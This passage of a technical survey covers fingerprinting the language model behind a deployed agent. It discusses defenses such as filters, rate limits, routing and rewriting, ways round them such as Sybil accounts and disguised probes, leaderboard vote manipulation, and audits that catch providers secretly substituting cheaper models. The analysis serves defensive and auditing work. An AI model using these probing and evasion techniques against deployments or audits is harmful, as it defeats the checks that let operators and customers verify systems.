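The total of 144 comes from judging the eight probes separately for each of the 18 services. The off-topic check stopped 92% of the probes, so it is a good defense against a merchant who downloads LLMmap and runs it unchanged. It would do little against a merchant who asks an on-topic question, such as how the buyer weighs two early deliveries against the cost of dry storage.

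AdaptPrint has weaknesses that could matter in a negotiation. It did badly on MiMo-V2.5, which writes much longer answers than the other models, because the extra words count against the match. It also assumes that one model answers throughout a conversation. The tests used assistants that give fairly long explanations, but a purchasing agent that replies "Two deliveries, please" gives the method very little text to compare.

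### What a rate limit buys

An identifier that needs N messages requires N/m accounts, rounded up, when a rate limit allows m messages per account. With a cap of three messages per account, the methods described so far compare as follows.

| Method | Messages | Accuracy in its own test | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptPrint, one initial question | 2 | 56–66%, 27 candidates | 1 |
| LLMmap, first three probes | 3 | about 90%, 42 candidates | 1 |
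| Three-probe set of Kurian and colleagues | 3 | 93.9%, 9 candidates | 1 |
| AdaptPrint, three initial questions | 6 | 80.6%, 27 candidates | 3 |
| LLMmap, all eight probes | 8 | 95.3%, 42 candidates | 3 |
| LLMmap, ordinary prompts | 30 | about 90%, 42 candidates | 10 |

With a cap of three messages per account, AdaptPrint needs three accounts to send its six messages, because each initial question and its follow-up have to stay in the same conversation. The three-probe methods need only one account, and the 30 ordinary prompts need ten. If the cap applies per day, a merchant with one account can collect the 30 answers in ten days.

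Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, call rate limits the easiest defense to deploy, but note that an attacker can evade them with a Sybil attack, spreading the messages over several accounts. Their method, which identifies the software and graphics processor running a model, needed at least 113 prompts to identify every component at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures, they repeated each prompt 50 times, for a total of 5,650 messages, which would take 1,884 accounts at three messages each. A rate limit is therefore a reasonable way to hide the hardware, though it hides the model poorly.

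A cap on queries per account is much more useful to a furniture maker that deals only with verified suppliers than to a public chatbot, because the furniture maker's accounts are harder to open. Ten email addresses cost almost nothing, but ten supplier accounts would require ten timber companies with registration numbers and trade references.

### The price of identification on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by public vote, has a similar problem. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. A developer that can recognize its own model could vote for it every time.

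Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, showed that a simple classifier can tell whether an answer came from a particular model. They collected 50 answers per prompt from each of 22 models and trained the classifier on how often each word appeared. Guessing would have been right half the time. For seven models they examined in detail, the classifier was right 92% to 96% of the time on ordinary English prompts, and with the best prompts, its accuracy exceeded 95% for most models. A classifier that used only the number of words in the answer was right 67% to 78% of the time.

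Asking "Who are you?" worked in more than 90% of cases for Huang and colleagues, compared with the 8.0% that Yan and colleagues found. The rates differ mostly because Huang and colleagues accepted the name of the model family or the company, while Yan and colleagues required the exact model. Chatbot Arena already discarded votes on answers that mentioned a model's name, so this question would not have helped an attacker there.

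In a simulation based on 1.7 million real votes, pushing the top model down one place took 557 malicious votes. The attacker had to submit about 35,000 prompts to cast them, because the site picks models at random and the target rarely comes up. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, studied a developer who can read its own model's logits. When 10% of the votes were malicious, all three of their test models moved by more than four places.

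Huang and colleagues expressed the price of an attack as

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_detector

where N is the number of prompts or votes, m the number allowed per account, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The other terms are the price of an account, of a single action and of the classifier. Training data for one prompt cost at most $2.20, which pays for 50 answers from each of 30 models. The 200 prompts in the study therefore cost $440, and without defenses that is nearly the whole price of the attack. Each countermeasure raises one of the terms.

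| Countermeasure | Effect on the attacker | Effect on honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Login with an email, phone or social media account | Raises c_account | Some may behave differently once they are no longer anonymous |
| Cap on actions per account | Lowers m | A cap at the median would restrict up to half of them |
| CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop software) for each vote | Raises c_action | A puzzle before every vote |
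| Rejecting or discounting repeated prompts | Adds about $2.20 per action | Common questions count for less |

The site already had bot protection and rate limits, and was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. Huang and colleagues also tried to detect attackers by their unusual voting patterns. This worked at first, but when the simulated attacker copied the public ranking in its other votes, it worked only if the site published a slightly falsified ranking.

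If every prompt has to be new, 35,000 prompts cost $77,000 instead of $440, which would deter many attackers. A merchant who needs 30 prompts would pay $66 under the same rule. If an account costs $5, a cap of three messages per account adds $50. These countermeasures add a small cost to each prompt, so they rely on the attacker needing a very large number of prompts, and identifying a single purchasing agent doesn't require that many.

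CAPTCHAs don't suit the plywood negotiation at all, because the merchant's sales agent is software too and an honest one would fail along with the rest. (Researchers have since turned the idea around and disguised probes as CAPTCHAs.)

### Costs for ordinary business

The filter that Pasquini and colleagues tested would flag ordinary replies in a negotiation. A buyer might normally say "I cannot provide a deposit before delivery," but the sentence begins like a stock refusal. A crude search for parts of model names would also flag any mention of Philadelphia, because it contains "Phi," the name of a Microsoft model family. If the application then sends the fixed sentence instead, the merchant gets no answer about the deposit. The random substitute is riskier, because a different model, perhaps a much weaker one, would negotiate for the furniture maker and could contradict an offer already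 made. Generating a second answer also takes more time and money.

A filter broad enough to block all five of LLMmap's query families would have to refuse whole classes of question, including the mildly controversial ones that developers train their models to answer carefully. This matters less for a purchasing agent than for a general chatbot, because few suppliers ask about topics like climate change. But a supplier may have a good reason to ask which company's model is reading its confidential price list, and the filter would treat that question as an attack.

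Account checks delay new suppliers, and some will sell to someone else. The message cap causes the most trouble because it has to leave room for an honest negotiation. The car sale in the first section involved ten terms, and a buyer allowed three messages would have to accept most of them unseen. If a typical plywood deal takes twelve messages, the cap must be at least twelve, which would let a single account run every method in the rate-limit table except the one that uses 30 ordinary prompts.

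## 2025–2026: routing queries across several models

A deployer that can't stop a merchant from asking questions can still change which model answers them. Suppose the furniture maker has two models, A and B, and a router that picks one for each message. Unlike a filter that sends refusals, the router gives every message a proper answer, but that answer can come from either model. LLMmap's developers had tried a small version of this when they replaced flagged answers with those of a randomly chosen model.

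### How mixing dilutes the evidence

If the router picks A with probability p and B otherwise, the merchant sees answers from the mixture

P = p·A + (1 − p)·B

where A and B stand for the probabilities that each model gives to each possible answer. A common measure of how far apart two such distributions lie is the total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum of the differences in probability over all answers y. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Between the mixture and A alone, it is

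TV(P, A) = ½ Σ |p·A(y) + (1 − p)·B(y) − A(y)| = (1 − p) · TV(A, B)

For example, suppose A recommends birch for the showroom floor 60% of the time and oak 40%, while B recommends birch 20% of the time and oak 80%. The distance between them is 0.4. If B answers one message in ten, the mixture recommends birch 56% of the time, and its distance from A is only 0.04. If a merchant considers A alone and the mixture equally likely, and guesses from one answer which is in use, the guess would be right at most 52% of the time.

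Sending more messages makes B easier to detect, but how much easier depends on B's answers. If B always gives answers that A never would, a single answer from B is enough. When A answers each message with probability p, the probability that B answers none of n messages is pⁿ. With p = 0.9, this falls to 4.7% after 29 messages, so 29 messages reveal B with 95% probability. The number of messages needed is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − p), so halving B's share roughly doubles it.

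If both models give the same answers at different rates, the merchant has to detect a shift in frequency. Suppose A recommends birch 50% of the time and B 70%. If B answers 10% of the messages, the frequency rises to 52%, and detecting the shift with 95% power and a 5% false-alarm rate takes about 6,800 messages. If B answers 20%, it takes about 1,700. The number of messages needed is proportional to 1/(1 − p)², where 1 − p is B's share, because sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of messages.

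*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) studies when each rate applies. Its method, IRIS, prompts a service for random digits or bits and counts "tells", which are replies that would be unusual for the model the service claims to run. The rate that needs fewer queries applies if many of B's replies are tells and almost none of A's are. In a test with 17 commercial models, the number of queries needed to tell a mixed stream from a pure one halved each time B's share doubled, from roughly 64 at 5% to 8 at 40%.

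That test measured how well IRIS ranked mixed streams above pure ones, which is easier than keeping false alarms below a fixed rate. If A produces a tell once in 100 replies, 29 replies from A alone will contain at least one tell 25% of the time. To keep false alarms at 5%, A must produce a tell less than about once in 580 replies, and confirming such a low rate takes many samples. Zhang and colleagues calculate that 3,000 reference replies from A support a test of at most 50 messages. A merchant can collect the reference replies from a rented copy of A.

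### A new model for each message or for each negotiation

If the router picks a model at random for each message, the merchant soon encounters every model in the pool. With two equally likely models that are easy to tell apart, the merchant has a 93.75% chance (1 − 2 × 0.5⁵) of seeing both within five messages and so knowing the pool. With five equally likely models, seeing each at least once takes about 11 messages on average.

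This assumes that one reply is enough to recognize a model. That is optimistic, but IRIS picked the right one of 17 commercial models 68% of the time from a single reply of eight random digits, and 98% of the time from 32 replies by the same model. LLMmap and AdaptPrint assume that one model wrote all the answers, which is not true when queries are routed across several models. A merchant could try to sort the replies by model first, but a model that reads another's messages earlier in the conversation may imitate their wording, which would make sorting harder.

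The router can instead draw one model at the start of each negotiation and have it write every reply. The merchant can then use any of the methods described so far as if there were no router. However, the merchant learns nothing about the other models in the pool, and what it has learned may not apply to the next negotiation. The calculation for five messages now applies to five negotiations, which could take years if the furniture maker buys plywood twice a year.

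Zhang and colleagues simulated cases in between, using a service that claimed to run GPT-4o mini but sent 30% of 80 queries to Llama 3.1 8B in blocks of varying length. When the service chose a model separately for each query, the test always detected the second model. It did so 97% of the time with blocks of about 4 queries and 77% of the time with blocks of about 16, because 80 queries then contain only about five independent choices. The estimate of Llama's share stayed close to 30% on average, but with the longest blocks its confidence interval contained the true share only 35% of the time. Longer blocks therefore make the second model harder to detect, but they give the merchant more replies from the current model before it switches.

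The deployer can also route queries by content. Cai and colleagues describe a dishonest provider that recognizes likely audit questions and sends only those to the genuine model. The furniture maker could use the same method to hide its model, sending the showroom question to B and everything about price to A. The merchant would then identify B with confidence and rehearse against the wrong model.

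This trick works only if the deployer can recognize probes, which was already the filters' weak point. Zhang and colleagues disguised their requests for random bits, for example as part of a line in a device log. A filter that looked for bare strings of bits in the output caught none of these probes, and a keyword filter on the input missed another disguised version. The disguised probes still distinguished five commercial models with 87% to 94% accuracy after one reply and 100% after eight. The researchers consider a router that can identify the purpose of each request the main unsolved threat to their method.

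### Naming a model and predicting it

The merchant wants to know the model's name mainly to predict what the model will do. As an invented example, suppose that A accepts a price of $30 per sheet with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.7. A merchant who knows only that a router picks each model half the time would still estimate the probability of acceptance at 0.8, which is within 0.1 of the true figure for either model.

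The distance formula implies that a merchant who mistakes the mixture for A misjudges the overall probability of any outcome by at most (1 − p) · TV(A, B). If B answers only one message in ten, a merchant who doesn't know about B is off by at most 10 percentage points, however much B differs from A. Adding a rarely used second model therefore does little to stop the merchant from predicting outcomes.

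The name's value depends on whether knowing it would change the merchant's offer. Suppose the merchant pays $25 per sheet of plywood and is considering two prices.

| Price | A accepts | B accepts | Expected profit against A | Against B | Against the 50/50 pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 0.9 | 0.7 | $4.50 | $3.50 | $4.00 |
| $32 | 0.8 | 0.3 | $5.60 | $2.10 | $3.85 |

A merchant who can identify the model asks A for $32 and B for $30, and earns an average of $4.55 per sheet. A merchant who knows only which models are in the pool asks for $30 every time and earns $4.00. Hiding the model therefore costs the merchant $0.55 per sheet, or $220 on an order of 400. If A and B accepted each price equally often, identifying the model would not raise the merchant's earnings, so routing between them would not help the furniture maker. The worst pool for this purpose is one whose models write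 differently but bargain alike, because the merchant can easily tell which model is answering and can predict its bargaining just as easily.

When the router picks a model at random for each message, a merchant can't know which model will answer next, even if it has correctly identified the model behind every earlier reply. If the router keeps one model for the whole session, the first few replies reveal which model will decide on the final offer.

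However, choosing a model at random for each message also gives the merchant repeated chances. Suppose A always rejects a certain offer and B always accepts it. If the router chooses one model for the whole session, the offer succeeds half the time, no matter how often the merchant repeats it. If the router chooses again for each message, making the offer three times succeeds 87.5% of the time, unless the earlier refusals lead B to refuse as well. Repetition would also help a prompt injection that works on only one of the two models. The furniture maker would have to set firm limits outside the models, such as a maximum price that the software checks before sending any acceptance.

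### What audits for substitution have found

Nearly all measurements of mixing come from audits for model substitution. These audits use the same formula, but the customer knows which model, A, it was promised and only checks whether any answers come from a cheaper model, B.

Cai and colleagues tested random mixing with a method that compares two sets of answers by how often their tokens match at the same position. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, the method repeatedly shuffles the two sets together and measures the difference again. They used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 3.1 models, and the substitute was a copy of the same model with its weights rounded to 8-bit numbers. When the copy supplied 20% of the answers, the test's power, or its chance of detecting the substitution, fell to about 0.05. This matched its false-alarm rate, so a positive result was no longer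 evidence of substitution.

This is weaker support for routing than it looks, because the compressed copy was almost the same model as the original. For smaller models, the test's power stayed below 0.2 even when the copy supplied every answer. The researchers also trained text classifiers to separate full models from compressed ones, and these were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. TV(A, B) in the formula was already tiny before the mixing reduced it further. A furniture maker that mixed a model with its compressed copy would be equally hard to catch, but the merchant could predict both models by rehearsing against either one.

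*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that uses ordinary questions, so that a provider can't easily recognize an audit and send it to the genuine model. The auditor sends each of 100 prompts once to the service and 100 times to its own copy of A, the advertised model. It then ranks each token in an answer by its position in A's list of likely next tokens, and scores the answer by the average logarithm of those ranks. If the service runs A, its score for each prompt is equally likely to fall anywhere among the 100 reference scores. If the service's scores fall in some positions too often across the prompts, the auditor concludes that it isn't running A.

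Zhu and colleagues varied the substitute's share of queries from 0 to 100% and averaged the test's power over the whole range. A test that always failed below a 60% share and always succeeded above it would score 0.4. Against copies rounded to 4-bit numbers, their test scored 0.39 for Gemma 2 9B, 0.59 for Mistral 7B and 0.64 for Llama 3.2 3B. Against 8-bit copies, it scored at most 0.13. It scored 0.86 to 0.90 when the provider had added a hidden system prompt that removed the model's restrictions. Zhu and colleagues did not test a provider that knew their method. The auditor also has to be able to run the advertised model, so the test can't be used on closed models.

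*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) addresses a weakness of these tests. A test strict enough to catch a small share of B may also flag honest providers, because they too change a model's output, for instance by using a different temperature or penalizing repeated words. Such settings shift all the answers together, whereas a substitute adds a few individual answers that are odd for A. API-TAIL removes the common shift and counts what is left.

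It does this by running each answer through a local copy of A and computing

z = Σ (s_t − H_t) / √(Σ σ_t²)

where s_t is the surprise of the t-th token (minus the logarithm of its probability under A), and H_t and σ_t² are the mean and variance of the surprise that A's own choices would produce at that point. API-TAIL first picks the single temperature that brings the sum of z over all the answers as close to zero as possible. It then counts the answers with z above 3 and compares the count with what honest versions of A produce under 16 to 19 common configurations. In one of the test settings, more than seven such answers out of 200 raised an alarm.

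The researchers built mixtures in which a substitute supplied 10% of the answers. These are some of the results.

| Claimed model, length of answers | Substitute | Power, 200 requests | Power, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | Previous release, third-party host | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Previous release, third-party host | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Previous release, developer's own platform | 0.00 | 0.00 |
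| Qwen3.8-27B, short | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B, short | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B, long | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute and setting. Models from another family were detectable even at a 5% share, with power of 0.54 to 0.96 at 200 requests. The false-alarm rate stayed below 7% for all 26 honest services that used no special settings. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor.

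When Mei and colleagues calibrated the rank-based test and the token-matching test on the same honest configurations, neither detected the main substitutes at a 10% share. They used their own adapted versions of both tests, so the comparison may overstate API-TAIL's advantage. Still, counting odd answers individually is a sensible way to look for a small share of B, because they aren't averaged with the other 90% of the answers.

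The one failure in the table is harder to explain. The same previous release was detectable from a third-party host but almost undetectable from the developer's own platform, where power on long answers stayed at 0.07 or below even when that release supplied a quarter of them. How a company hosts a model can evidently matter as much as which model it is. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues compared companies that served the same open model, their test distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of hosts, including two that advertised the same numerical precision.

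For the furniture maker, these audits suggest that someone who knows A and can ask a few hundred questions will soon detect a clearly different model, even if it answers only a small share of queries. A close relative of A can stay hidden, but adding it changes little about how the agent bargains.

### Naming the models behind a router

The merchant has a harder task than these auditors because it hasn't been told what A is. An auditor only has to notice that the answers don't match one reference, while the merchant has to work out how many models are answering, which ones they are, and what share of the answers each one gives. AdaptPrint's 27 candidates make 351 possible pairs, and the 165 models in Bruckner's collection make 13,530, before considering shares or larger pools. The more combinations the merchant tries, the more likely it is that a wrong one fits by chance.

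The mixture is a bigger obstacle than the large number of candidates, because a profile halfway between two models may look like a third. Zhang and colleagues show that the number of queries needed to identify a single model grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, as long as every pair is reasonably distinct. API-TAIL and the rank-based test also require running models locally to score the replies. The merchant can't do this with closed models, so it has to compare text samples instead.

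IRIS comes closest to directly testing whether models can be identified behind a router. For each reply, a classifier estimates how likely each known model is to have written it. IRIS averages these estimates and looks for the weighted mix of the models' typical profiles that best matches the average. The weights indicate which model is the substitute, and IRIS estimates the substitute's share of the replies from the number of telltale signs.

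Zhang and colleagues built mixtures from all 272 ordered pairs of their 17 commercial models. They set aside 54 pairs as too hard to separate, mostly because the models were closely related or the claimed model's replies weren't distinctive. In the remaining 218 pairs, IRIS detected a 30% share of the substitute model, B, from 80 queries with an average power of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. When the substitute was in its library, IRIS could also identify it and estimated its share with a typical error of 4 percentage points. When they removed the substitute from the library, the average power was still 0.78, but IRIS could give only a lower limit for the share.

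Detection varied widely between model pairs. The test detected Qwen3-235B in a stream from Gemini 2.5 Pro every time, but it never detected GPT-4o mini in a stream from Claude 3.5 Haiku. With the 54 hard pairs included, about half of all pairs were reliably detectable.

This is still an audit of a known claim, because the researchers gave IRIS the name of the model the service was supposed to run and made the mixtures themselves. No published study appears to have measured how well an outsider can identify the models in an unknown pool from ordinary conversation, so the merchant's chances are uncertain. The merchant's best strategy may be to analyze each reply separately, which the digit experiment suggests is feasible when the merchant can choose the question. A sales agent would need an excuse to ask for eight random digits, but asking for a made-up order reference number might work.

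### What routing costs

Most companies that use routers want to save money, and they often do. Agrawal and Gupta (2025), in *LLMRank*, trained a router on 11 models from 2023 and tested it on 5,193 prompts. Their measurements appear below, with an added calculation for a router that chooses by coin toss.

| What answers | Average quality (0 to 1) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, the best single model | 0.812 | $17.24 |
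| LLMRank, set for quality | 0.843 | $5.78 |
| LLMRank, balanced | 0.794 | $1.41 |
| Mistral 7B, the cheapest model | 0.571 | $0.71 |
| Coin toss between GPT-4 and Mistral 7B (calculated) | 0.69 | $8.97 |

LLMRank beat the best single model at a third of the cost because it identified which questions the cheaper models could handle. *LLMRouter* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 16 routers on a pool of 18 newer models and found that trained routers also beat the strongest single model, scoring 14.6% higher in relative terms. Always using the largest model cost the most and gave only mediocre results. No router was best at everything, and simpler ones did better on tight budgets.

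A router that chooses at random to keep the model secret gets none of these gains. In the table, the coin toss costs more than six times as much as the balanced version of LLMRank and gives worse answers. The furniture maker could avoid the loss in quality by tossing the coin between two equally good models, but it wouldn't save anything.

A router trained for quality, however, may hide very little, because it usually sends similar questions to the same model, and messages about plywood prices are all much alike. Agrawal and Gupta also note that routers trained without regard to cost often send nearly every query to one strong model. The merchant would then face a single model for the whole negotiation, even though the furniture maker pays to maintain several.

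The added delay depends on how the router chooses a model. A random draw takes almost no time, but LLMRank must analyze the prompt before the reply can start, partly by having a small model attempt the task.

Switching models during a conversation also reduces the benefit of prompt caching. Many providers store the results of processing the earlier part of a conversation, which makes the next call faster and cheaper. A different model can't use these results, so it has to process everything it hasn't seen before at full price. If two models alternate, the furniture maker may pay full price for the whole conversation twice, and more if the stored results expire between messages. A router that keeps the same model for the whole session avoids this cost.

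The most serious drawback for a purchasing agent is inconsistency. The second model can read what the first one promised, but it may weigh the terms differently. Suppose model A has insisted on free delivery in exchange for a higher price, and model B takes over and accepts the higher price without mentioning delivery. The merchant has no reason to point this out. A sudden change from long, polite paragraphs to one-line answers would also reveal to the merchant, without any probe, that a second model is involved. More coordination between models doesn't reliably solve these problems. Feng and colleagues found that routers that consult several models in turn were not consistently better than those that make a single choice, and that the extra rounds often added cost and redundant information.

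Keeping the same model throughout each negotiation therefore looks like the better choice for the furniture maker. It keeps the caching discount and a consistent bargaining position, and it makes last month's identification less useful. But a merchant who identifies the model early can use that knowledge until the deal is done.

### The same mixing in a dishonest provider's hands

Unlike the furniture maker, a provider that sells access to a particular model has promised to supply that model. With a mixture, it can break that promise by charging for the expensive model and answering one request in five with a cheaper one, hoping that no customer collects enough answers to prove it. Zhang and colleagues cite another group's study of unofficial resellers, in which about 45.8% of the services failed a fingerprint check. One that claimed to offer GPT-5 had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small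 open model.

The furniture maker could be a victim too, if it rents its model through such a reseller. Better ways to hide a mixture of models from the merchant would also make it harder for the furniture maker to check which model it is paying for.

Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test available in 2025 could reliably catch a provider determined to hide which model was answering, and they recommended attested hardware instead. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the processor that the provider's staff can't tamper with. The hardware signs a statement of which software and weights it has loaded, and the customer compares this with the published values for the promised model. The customer's encrypted connection has to end inside the sealed area, so that a router in front of it can't send queries to a different model.

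They measured the overhead for Llama 3 8B on an Nvidia H100 processor.

| Measure | Requests at once | Without sealed area | With sealed area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms |
| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 |

Hardware attestation would reduce a busy provider's throughput by about 3%, which Cai and colleagues consider manageable. The greater difficulty is that providers have to agree to use it, and customers have to trust the hardware manufacturer instead of the provider. A company that keeps its weights secret would also have to publish a checksum for each version so that customers could compare it with the signed statement.

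Attestation wouldn't force the furniture maker to reveal its model to the merchant. The provider sends the signed statement to its customer, the furniture maker, which can check it and keep it private. The furniture maker could verify both models in its pool this way and still route between them.

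## 2025–2026: rewriting answers with a second model

Routing changes which model writes a reply, but each reply keeps the style of the model that wrote it. A deployer can instead use one model and have a second, the rewriter, reword its replies before they go out. The furniture maker then has the same model bargaining throughout, which avoids the contradictions that can arise when models take turns. But it pays for a second call per message, and the rewriter could change a price or date by mistake.

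### What a rewriter changes

Suppose the purchasing agent writes, "Certainly! Based on your offer, here are our terms: 400 sheets at $30, with delivery by May 12. Unfortunately, we cannot pay a deposit." The rewriter turns this into "We'd take 400 sheets at $30 if they arrive by May 12. A deposit isn't possible." This removes the stock opening and changes the sentence structure, but keeps the quantity, price, date and refusal in the same order.

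Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, measured how much each feature of a text reveals about its source. They collected 11,000 answers from each of five commercial models of 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 per model and tested it on the rest, then removed or scrambled parts of the text and trained a new classifier on the altered text. They repeated this with four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

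| What the classifier received | Five commercial models | Four small open models |
|---|---|---|
| The full answer | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| Words only, without punctuation or layout | 95.1% | 93.8% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Layout only (headings, lists, bold type) | 73.1% | 77.7% |
| The letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.6% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 20% | 25% |

Word choice alone is almost enough to identify these models. GPT-4o favored "certainly," "such as" and "overall," while Claude favored "according to" and "based on." A classifier given only the first token of an answer was right about half the time. A rewriter changes these features, so rewriting initially looks like a promising defense.

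The rewriting model also adds its own stylistic patterns. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that after a language model rewrote texts by human authors, classifiers tended to predict that those authors were older and less empathetic than before. A furniture maker's messages to suppliers might sound colder after rewriting.

New wording doesn't necessarily hide anything. If A and B are the distributions of two models' replies, and R(A) and R(B) are the distributions after rewriting, then the distance used in the section on routing obeys

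TV(R(A), R(B)) ≤ TV(A, B)

Rewriting can't make two models easier to tell apart, because a merchant who had the original replies could run them through the same rewriter. But it may leave the distance between them unchanged. If the rewriter only replaces every "Certainly" with "Of course," a merchant who knows this can look for "Of course" instead. The distance shrinks only when the rewriter makes different replies more alike, for example by deleting "Certainly," "Sure" and "Great question."

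### Seven instructions for the rewriter

Kurian and colleagues tested rewriting in August 2025 on the nine small models from their study of three-probe attacks. Without any defense, LLMmap correctly identified eight of the models in all 20 runs and SmolLM2 in 18 of 20. They then had a second model reword the answers before LLMmap received them. For each run, they picked this rewriter at random from the other eight models. They tried seven rewriting instructions, each with 20 runs per model, or 180 runs per instruction.

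| Instruction to the rewriter, in brief | LLMmap named the right model | LLMmap named the rewriter | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A long list of rules, including putting plausible false details in place of clues | 31.1% | 17.2% | 0.968 |
| 2. Revise only where necessary | 47.4% | 15.2% | 0.968 |
| 3. Anonymize, but keep the sentence structure | 36.6% | 18.8% | 0.944 |
| 4. Avoid identifying details and keep the full meaning | 36.6% | 17.2% | 0.955 |
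| 5. Edit a reply that a model produced by accident | 30.5% | 20.0% | 0.960 |
| 6. Disguise the reply as part of a security exercise | 24.4% | 17.2% | 0.956 |
| 7. A short request to reword | 31.1% | 17.7% | 0.958 |

Cosine similarity measures how close the rewritten answer is in meaning to the original, with 1 as the highest score.

With the sixth instruction, LLMmap identified the correct model in 44 of 180 runs (24%), compared with 178 of 180 without a defense. This was still more than twice the 11% expected from random guessing among the nine models. Accuracy ranged from 5% to 45% depending on the model, and SOLAR was the hardest to hide. Rewriting also weakened the researchers' own three-probe classifier, which made 5 to 15 errors in 20 attempts on each model.

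The second instruction did clearly worse than most of the others. It relied on the rewriter to pick out the identifying phrases, which a small model may not do well. The differences among the better instructions are less reliable, since the gap between 24.4% and 31.1% is only about 1.4 standard errors. The short request did as well as the long list of rules. All seven instructions asked the rewriter to preserve the tone, style or sentence structure, so the experiment tested only light editing. An instruction to change the style completely might hide the model's identity better.

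LLMmap identified the rewriter in 15% to 20% of runs, which helps the merchant little if the rewriter changes at random and doesn't influence the bargaining. Some rewriters may have been identifiable because they answered the probe themselves instead of rewording the reply. They had the question because every instruction included the merchant's message alongside the reply. Including the message also lets any prompt injection in it reach a second model. The furniture maker could give the rewriter only the reply, but a reply such as "Yes, both" is hard to reword without the question.

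Kurian and colleagues point out that repeated tests could defeat the defense, because the right name may come up more often than any other even if each test is right only 30% of the time. At 24.4% accuracy, a merchant who ran LLMmap 20 times would get the right name about five times. Unless LLMmap often makes the same mistake, few wrong names would come up as often. But 20 runs require 160 messages, more than in 13 twelve-message negotiations.

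### Classifiers trained on rewritten answers

Kurian and colleagues do not report retraining LLMmap on rewritten answers, so the fall to 24% may not hold against an identifier that adapts to the rewriting. Sun and colleagues had already tried such retraining with their own models and classifier. They used a second model, such as GPT-4o mini, to paraphrase each answer, translate it into Chinese or summarize it in one paragraph, and trained a new classifier on each version.

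| Version of the answers | Five commercial models | Four small open models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.8% | 96.3% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| Summarized | 58.1% | 57.5% |

After training on rewritten examples, the classifier lost only four to six percentage points of accuracy to paraphrasing. The four small models are similar in size to most of the models Kurian and colleagues tried to hide, and both groups include the same version of Mistral 7B. Retraining would therefore probably restore much of LLMmap's accuracy. How much is uncertain, because Sun and colleagues had thousands of examples per model and fairly long answers to general requests. Neither study retrained a classifier against a rewriter that changes at random, which should be harder.

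Sun and colleagues conclude that models differ in what they write as well as how they word it. The Chinese translations support this, since translation removes nearly all of the English wording. Some of the remaining evidence may be layout, such as lists, which translation can preserve. Length and level of detail can also survive. Another model they used to compare the answers described GPT-4o's as detailed and Claude's as brief. Summarizing removes much of this detail and lowered accuracy far more than paraphrasing did, but the resulting 58.1% is still nearly three times the accuracy expected from guessing.

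Adding a sentence about format to the prompt worked about as well as paraphrasing and costs much less. When Sun and colleagues told the four small models to write plain text without lists or bold type, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 91.4%. Limiting answers to a single paragraph of 100 words reduced it to 93.0%. The furniture maker can put both instructions in its system prompt without a second model or extra delay, so it makes sense to try this before paying for a rewriter.

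Retraining the classifier would take the merchant 50,400 calls, 25,200 to generate the answers in LLMmap's training set and another 25,200 to rewrite each of them once. A merchant who doesn't know which rewriter the furniture maker uses could pick one at random for each answer. This would take the same number of calls, but the classifier would probably be less accurate than one trained on the right rewriter.

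### What White and colleagues paraphrased

A merchant can collect material for such a classifier by asking ordinary questions. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (*Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, 2026) wanted to trace scam bots to the companies whose models power them, without alerting the scammers. They had a small model, Qwen-4B-Instruct, hold ordinary conversations with agents on 70 topics, including the sale of a used phone and the price of an item at a flea market. The agents ran on six base models under 40 system prompts, and the conversations produced 240,000 transcripts.

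Their classifier used counts of words and short strings of characters, plus 29 measures of style such as sentence length and the frequency of commas and contractions. It identified the right base model 98% of the time from a few turns of conversation. It even distinguished the two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, with 95% accuracy.

A merchant dealing with an unfamiliar agent may not reach 98%. White and colleagues divided their data by conversation, so the classifier had probably trained on other conversations with the same system prompts. It also had only six candidates to choose from.

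They also trained a classifier to decide whether two conversations came from the same agent, meaning the same base model with the same system prompt. The classifier takes the opening turns of both conversations together and estimates the probability of a match. They tested it on five system prompts that were not used in training. In the main test, non-matching pairs had the same base model and differed only in the system prompt. The AUC was 0.768 with one conversation from each agent and 0.943 with 50.

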